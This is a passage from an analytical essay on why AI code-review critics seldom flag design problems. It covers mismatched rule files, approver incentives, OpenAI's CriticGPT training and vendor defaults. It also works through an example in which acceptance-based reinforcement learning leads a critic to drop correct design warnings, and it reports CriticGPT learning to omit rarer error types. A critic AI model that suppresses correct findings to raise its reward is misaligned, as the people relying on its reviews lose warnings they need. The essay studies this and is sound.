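Yu and colleagues then gave the agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37 to 31 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 40 to 35 percent, and no agent's rate fell below 30 percent. In one case, the agent was supposed to reuse an existing implementation wherever it was available. The agent recognised the implementation but didn't prioritise it, and its code sometimes still repeated the logic. Some of the constraints came from the discussion of the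 change that had resolved the issue, so the agents had better hints than a reviewer normally would.

This suggests that lack of knowledge explains only a small part of the violations. However, all the models date from 2025. A vote of three models also decided what counted as a violation, and the vote agreed with human experts on 80.8 percent of a sample, so some of the remaining violations may be mistaken verdicts. (Yu and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79, but 80.8 percent agreement on three possible verdicts would give about 0.7.) Many of the constraints are also closer to bugs than to design. One required developers to catch only one specific error when locking a file, because catching a wider class would hide failures that existing users relied on seeing.

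The 80.8 percent figure is useful evidence about critics because the voting models did what a critic given a project's rules would do, which is judge whether a change complies with a constraint. They did this fairly well, but finding the right constraint was harder. Yu and colleagues' automatic matching proposed 2,458 links between issues and constraints, and human annotators rejected 27 percent of them. A critic that relied on all the proposed links would have raised many objections based on rules that were irrelevant or too vague to check.

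### Rules that don't match the code

A rule covers only a decision that somebody has already made, and it may not match the code. Ghimire and Damian looked for dependency rules in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects. Only 115 of the projects had rules that a program could check, with 184 such rules in total.

Ghimire and Damian confirmed that existing code broke 33 of these rules, or 18 percent, on the day the rules were written. Nearly all of those stayed broken, while only four rules held at first and broke later. Rules can become outdated, but in the short history of these files, a bigger problem was that teams had described the design they wanted instead of the one they had. One project told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because the team was removing it. The code contained 132 MUI imports at the time, and 74 were left when Ghimire and Damian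 took their snapshot.

A critic that is told such a rule is a goal can apply it sensibly, objecting to a new import and leaving the old ones alone. But most of the files don't indicate which rules are goals. A critic that searches the repository finds a rule against the import and dozens of examples of it, and may reasonably treat the rule as out of date.

Statements about the location of files and folders were much more reliable. Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2 percent of the file and folder names in these documents were wrong. When a name did go out of date, somebody corrected it 61 percent of the time, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The difference is plausible because an agent fails visibly when it looks for a missing folder, but gets no error when it reads a rule that the code already breaks.

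### When the rules themselves are under review

If critics rely on written rules, someone has to check those rules, and critics are poor at this. Yang and colleagues tested three critics on changes to instruction files. These files contain prose rules rather than code, so the results don't measure how well critics review a program's design, but they do show that a critic with the whole repository can still miss nearly everything that people notice.

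Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns. OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered 3.9 percent of them, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered 3.2 percent, and Codex with GPT-5.5 recovered 1.3 percent. Together they recovered 6.9 percent. Yang and colleagues didn't measure precision or credit the critics for valid points that the human reviewers had missed.

Some of the concerns required knowledge that isn't in a repository, such as whether a team wants a rule at all. No critic recovered more than five of the 98 objections that a rule went too far. But other concerns needed only a search of the project. Human reviewers had pointed out 38 references to files, commands or practices that never existed in the project, and the critics recovered none of them. In one of these cases, OpenCode praised the instruction file for describing the folder structure correctly, even though the file mentioned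 a folder that didn't exist.

Yang and colleagues suspect that the critics have trouble questioning these files because the agents also load them as their own instructions. A simpler explanation is that the test used each product's built-in review command, which its makers presumably designed for code. In 69 percent of the pull requests collected, the instruction file came with changes to other files, and nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters and didn't discuss the instructions. Yang and colleagues also note that review agents do far better on code. Running the same critics with a prompt that asks whether each rule is true of the repository would show how much of the failure came from what they were asked to do.

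## Why approvers and raters let design problems pass

A critic may detect a design problem but leave it out of its review because its prompt or filters exclude such findings, or because its training made it less likely to mention them. Companies adjust prompts, filters and training partly based on how people react to reviews, and those people usually see code that works and have little time to read it.

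### What an objection costs the approver

An approver who overlooks the missing percentage check in the shop's discount function may have to deal with a wrong invoice within days. By the time the duplicated rounding causes trouble, they may have moved to another team. With a 36 percent chance of a rule change, the duplicate creates about three hours of extra work on average. If there is a one-in-five chance that the author and the approver will be the people who do that work, their expected share is 36 minutes. Removing the duplicate now would take them an hour, including another round of review, so an objection would save the shop time overall but give the two of them more work.

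Asking for a better design also delays the merge, which already takes longer at companies that have adopted coding agents. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University compared software companies before and after they adopted the agents, using records from more than 700 companies up to March 2026. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by about half, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

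The same research suggests that approvers don't simply accept code without scrutiny. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the share of pull requests in which reviewers required changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35 percent. Companies also had 14 percent more of their employees reviewing code. People still wrote about three-quarters of the review comments, although 80 percent of the companies used some AI reviewer. But these figures don't separate requests about bugs from requests about design, and reviewers may have asked for more changes because the agents' code had more bugs.

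Other changes get no human attention. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers, in which pull requests merged without any review rose 31.3 percent between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. If that figure refers to the number of unreviewed pull requests rather than their share of the total, much of the rise may just reflect more pull requests overall.

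A company can also make approval more attractive by setting a target. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that committed in mid-2025 to doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The human review that remained was increasingly approval without comment, while the rate at which developers reverted changes stayed flat. The flat revert rate is mildly reassuring about bugs but is weak evidence about design, because developers usually revert a change when it breaks something, and they can add a redundant second rounding routine without breaking anything.

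A second reviewer may not help much either. In a study of agent-written pull requests covered in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), people merged 81.2 percent of those with one reviewer and 80.3 percent of those with several people involved. The two groups aren't quite comparable, since single reviewers mostly handled new features and larger groups mostly handled fixes. The data also don't cover what happened after the merge, including whether the extra reviewers prevented later trouble.

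### How OpenAI trained a critic on inserted bugs

Approvers react to a critic once it is in use. Before that, a company may pay raters to judge its reviews, and the critic learns from their judgements. The best-documented example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the procedure:

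1. A contractor takes a piece of code that ChatGPT wrote and edits it to insert a subtle bug. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, then describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The same contractor compares three critiques written by models with that description. A form asks, on scales from 1 to 7, whether each critique found the inserted bug, missed any "clear and severe" problem, or contained a nitpick or an invented problem. It also asks how good the critique is overall.
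3. OpenAI trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the critic so that it writes critiques the reward model scores highly.

Raters were instructed to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. Nitpicks carried no fixed deduction, but a rater who thought a comment petty could lower the critique's overall rating, and the reward model learned to predict those lower ratings. Design problems are seldom clear and severe at the time of review, so a rater could easily class a comment about one as a nitpick.

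The method worked well for bugs. On ChatGPT's natural mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors 63 percent of the time, and CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per critique.

Inserted bugs helped because they gave raters something definite to check. Raters agreed most on whether a critique had found the inserted bug. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially when there was no known bug. Critics that OpenAI trained without inserted bugs did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because the inconsistent ratings had produced a poor reward model.

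The training also narrowed what the critic reported. CriticGPT's advantage over ordinary ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on bugs that people had found in ChatGPT's natural output. McAleese and colleagues write that it "learns to omit" many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. This is direct evidence that training can make a critic stop mentioning a class of fault, although the faults in this case were bugs, not design problems.

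CriticGPT could hardly have learned much about design anyway, because the pieces of code averaged 300 to 400 tokens, or perhaps 40 lines, and it had no other files to read. Each piece was a short answer to a single question, so there was no existing module, such as one for handling money, that its author could have overlooked.

### What an inserted design problem would look like

OpenAI's method could in principle extend to design problems. A contractor would start from a version of `apply_discount` that calls `round_to_cent`, replace the call with a copy of its arithmetic, and check that every test still passes. The reference note would be "repeats `round_to_cent` in the money module." Researchers have already inserted code smells and tight coupling into real projects automatically, so producing the examples isn't the main difficulty.

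A rater with that note could tell within a minute whether a critique mentioned the duplicate. Judging whether the inserted change is a real fault would take longer for some design problems than for others.

| Inserted problem | What the rater has to check | Feasible in minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated rounding | Whether two short functions do the same job | Yes |
| A dependency cycle between invoices and money | Two import statements in two files | Yes |
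| The faster of two ways to erase a huge page | Page size, processor type, kernel settings and how much a pause matters | Only for a kernel expert |
| A board game with no class for a house or a store | Whether anyone will extend the game | No, because it depends on the future |

Raters could probably check for duplication and forbidden dependencies, and a program could do some of that checking. Judging design trade-offs would need experts, who would cost more and might still disagree.

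Two problems would remain even for the easy cases. CriticGPT's reward model learned from the overall rating, so a rater who correctly noted that a critique had found the duplicate could still rank it below one that found a trivial bug. The company would have to tell raters how much weight to give design problems, or reward the critic directly for finding the inserted problem. If most of the inserted problems were duplicates, the critic might also learn to omit other design problems, as CriticGPT did with the rarer types of bug. A critic that reliably reported duplicates would still be useful.

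### From CriticGPT to a reviewer for real projects

OpenAI's later work moved beyond short code but put more weight on avoiding unwanted comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. Giving GPT-5 these abilities helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved the results further.

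Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in return for comments that developers would trust, because people bypass a noisy tool. They want the reviewer to favour findings with the highest value on this formula:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

They add that a correct comment can have negative value if it is mainly about style, such as one pointing out a typo in a code comment in somebody's personal research notebook.

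The formula can cover design problems, but its result depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose a critic is 90 percent sure that the shop's rounding is a duplicate, checking the claim takes 12 minutes, and a false alarm wastes half an hour. Over the life of the code, removing the duplicate saves about three hours and takes one, a net saving of two. The comment is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.55 hours. If one counts only the time saved before the end of the month, the saving is roughly zero, and the comment is worth about minus a quarter of an hour even if the author ignores it. Trębacz and colleagues don't specify a period, and a company that estimates savings from developers' immediate reactions will in effect choose a short one.

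Trębacz and colleagues also distinguish this reviewer from the automated checks that OpenAI uses while training models to write code. Those checks are designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms are acceptable because nobody has to read each one. Such a check could report duplicates freely without annoying developers, but Trębacz and colleagues don't mention using one for design.

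### What products show by default

The two largest vendors both set their pull request reviewers to concentrate on serious bugs. According to its documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review* focuses by default on correctness, meaning bugs that would break production. Two of its three severity labels, "Important" and "Pre-existing", refer to bugs, so a design problem can only be labeled "Nit", a minor issue worth fixing. A breach of the project's own written instructions is also a nit unless the team decides otherwise. Anthropic's sample configuration, which teams can adapt, treats refactoring suggestions as nits at most and allows five nits per review.

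Codex applies a stricter cut-off. It rates findings from P0 (critical) to P3 (a suggestion), according to *Codex CLI Automatic Code Review* (2026). On GitHub it posts only P0 and P1 findings, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. Duplicated rounding would probably rank below P1 and not be posted.

Teams can change both defaults. OpenAI's documentation suggests that a team can tell Codex to treat documentation typos as P1, and the same should work for duplicated routines. The sample rules in *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026) also describe a safe way to comply, and one includes an exception. The shop could write: "Do not round money outside the money module. Safe path: call `round_to_cent`." But someone has to think of the rule first, and the developers who would benefit most may not know they have a duplication problem.

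Anthropic's other review tools suggest that the default is a choice about what to show. The `/code-review` command, which developers can run on their own computers before submitting a change, reports opportunities for reuse and simplification as well as bugs. `/simplify` looks only for such clean-ups and applies them. Anthropic gives no accuracy figures for either, so it isn't clear how well they find duplicates across files. Still, a test of the pull request product alone would partly measure its settings. Default settings may also partly explain why the four tools in c-CRAB seldom commented on design.

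### Cloudflare's separate reviewers

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built its own AI code review system with a separate reviewer for code quality. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how up to seven specialised agents examine a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) and a coordinating model decides what to post. The system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests between 10 March and 9 April 2026.

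| Reviewer | All findings | Suggestions | Warnings | Critical findings | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 74,898 | 38,464 | 29,974 | 6,460 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | 26,432 | 16,839 | 9,438 | 155 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 14,615 | 9,518 | 5,032 | 65 | 0.4% |
| Security | 11,985 | 5,816 | 5,685 | 484 | 4.0% |
| Compliance with engineering rules | 9,654 | 5,019 | 4,411 | 224 | 2.3% |
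| Instruction files for agents | 6,878 | 4,185 | 2,675 | 18 | 0.3% |
| Release | 745 | 405 | 321 | 19 | 2.6% |

The seven reviewers' findings add up to 145,207, although Cloudflare gives a total of 159,103. Either way, the code quality reviewer produced about half of them.

That doesn't mean half of the findings concerned design. Cloudflare defines a critical finding as one that will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit, so the code quality reviewer's 6,460 critical findings must be mostly bugs. They made up 8.6 percent of its findings, compared with 4 percent for security, although Cloudflare writes that security had the highest proportion. The reviewer evidently looks for faults of every kind. Design problems are most likely to be among its 38,464 suggestions (about 0.8 per merge request), which probably also include remarks about names and layout. Some suggestions will be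 repeats, because the system reports an unfixed problem again each time it reviews a new version.

A design finding then has to get past the coordinator, which drops nitpicks, speculative issues and findings that contradict the project's conventions. The convention filter could remove a sound objection to copied code if copying is common in the project. Findings kept as suggestions don't prevent approval, and if the developer replies "won't fix", the system treats the finding as resolved. Another obstacle, which Cloudflare acknowledges, is that its reviewers regularly struggle with architecture because they lack information about why a system has its current design.

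### What "less than 1% marked incorrect" measures

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1 percent of the tool's findings as incorrect. The figure covers only the findings left after the tool had tried to remove false positives. It suggests that people at Anthropic don't often find the comments plainly wrong.

Engineers marked less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect, but the true share of incorrect findings could be higher, because engineers can ignore a comment without rating it. Suppose the tool posts 1,000 findings, and engineers rate 50 of them and mark nine as incorrect. Those nine are 0.9 percent of all findings but 18 percent of the rated ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many findings were rated.

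More importantly, the error rate doesn't measure recall. A critic that correctly reported missing input checks and nothing else would have an error rate of zero while overlooking every design problem. Anthropic also reports that 54 percent of its pull requests now get substantive comments, up from 16 percent, but those comments may be about bugs, and many presumably come from the tool itself.

### Which comments developers act on

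A better measure of usefulness is whether the author changes the code. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46 percent on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53 percent on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues don't break these rates down by type of comment, and neither Anthropic nor Cloudflare gives acceptance rates by type.

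The evidence on how developers respond to different types of review comment is indirect. Uber's developers disliked AI comments about style but welcomed those about best practice. Beller and colleagues found that code authors act on many maintainability comments from human reviewers. Many of the resulting changes were small, though, and renaming a variable is much less work than moving a function to another module. Code authors probably accept design comments less often than bug reports, but the size of the difference is unknown.

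### A critic that earns points for acceptance

Even a moderate difference in acceptance rates can change what a critic reports. Suppose a critic earns one point for each comment that leads to a change and loses half a point for each comment that doesn't, because it took someone's time. Over 100 pull requests, it makes 60 comments about bugs and 40 about duplicated code. The comments about duplication are right more often, but the developers are busy.

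| | Bug comments | Design comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right | 48 | 36 | 84 |
| Accepted | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Points | 42 − 9 = 33 | 8 − 16 = −8 | 25 |

During reinforcement learning, the critic writes several reviews of the same pull request, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A review with a comment about duplication scores 0.2 points lower on average than the same review without it, so the critic gradually stops making such comments. Its score rises from 25 to 33, and the share of its comments that authors accept rises from 50 to 70 percent. But the share that are correct falls from 84 to 80 percent, and the critic no longer gives 36 correct warnings that it gave before.

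With these points, the critic gains from a type of comment only if authors accept more than a third of those comments. If the critic couldn't tell teams apart, even a team that accepted 60 percent of design comments would stop getting them. The process is also hard to reverse, because once the critic stops reporting duplicates, authors who would now accept such comments have no way to show it.

Whether the critic keeps making design comments depends on the scoring rule. If ignored comments carried no penalty, the design comments would earn 8 points and the critic would keep making them, but the rule would not discourage false alarms. A better rule would deduct points only for wrong comments. The critic would then earn 8 points for accepted design comments and lose 2 for the four mistaken ones, for a net gain of 6.

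That requires feedback that separates "this is wrong" from "this is right, but I won't fix it". Anthropic collects a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each comment and uses the counts to tune its reviewer, but its documentation tells developers to click thumbs-down for anything "wrong or noisy", which puts both kinds of feedback in the same count. Cloudflare's system already responds differently to "won't fix" and "I disagree", so its records could be used to separate them. None of the three companies describes training a critic with points like those in the example, and it is uncertain how strongly their methods favour accepted comments.

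### Whether fewer comments keep people reading

Some filtering is clearly necessary. Defenders of these filters usually argue that developers stop reading a critic that comments too much, and then miss the serious bugs as well. Cloudflare's first attempt, a plain prompt with a diff, produced a flood of vague suggestions and invented errors. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on correct and faulty solutions to more than 700 small programming tasks and found that the models often rejected correct code. They did so more often when the prompt also asked them to explain and fix the fault, as reviews normally require.

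Whether the critic should leave out correct design comments depends on how much an extra comment reduces the author's attention. Suppose an author properly reads a lone bug comment 90 percent of the time, and reading it saves five hours. The comment then saves 4.5 hours on average. If one in five readers acts on an added design comment and saves two hours, each reading of that comment saves another 0.4 hours on average. If adding it lowers the chance of the author reading both comments to 80 percent, the pair saves 0.8 × 5.4 = 4.3 hours, and the critic should leave the design comment out. At 85 percent, the pair saves 4.6 hours, and the design comment is worth adding. The break-even point is about 83 percent.

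The companies cite experience in support of their filters but report no measurements of this drop. Cloudflare points out that engineers overrode its system on only 0.6 percent of merge requests. But suggestions never block a merge, so engineers don't need to override them, and the override rate doesn't measure whether engineers find them annoying. At Anthropic, pull requests of more than 1,000 lines average 7.5 findings, and engineers mark very few of the tool's findings as incorrect. This is weak evidence that developers will put up with several comments if they trust them, but not that they read them all.

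The defence also supports making fewer comments overall, not favouring bugs over design problems. A critic limited to three comments could drop a warning about an input that can never occur and keep one about a duplicate rounding routine. Design findings could also be reported outside the approver's review. An author who runs a local review before submitting can remove a duplicate without adding to anyone's queue. A monthly review of the whole code base, like the one Böckeler tried, doesn't compete with bug reports for an approver's attention, though its report may go unread.

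A company could settle much of this with a randomised trial. The critic would report only bugs on half of the pull requests, and could add at most one design comment on each of the others. If authors fixed the reported bugs equally often in both halves, the design comments would have distracted them little from the bugs. If they fixed a noticeably smaller share in the second half, that would justify the filters, at least for design comments delivered this way.
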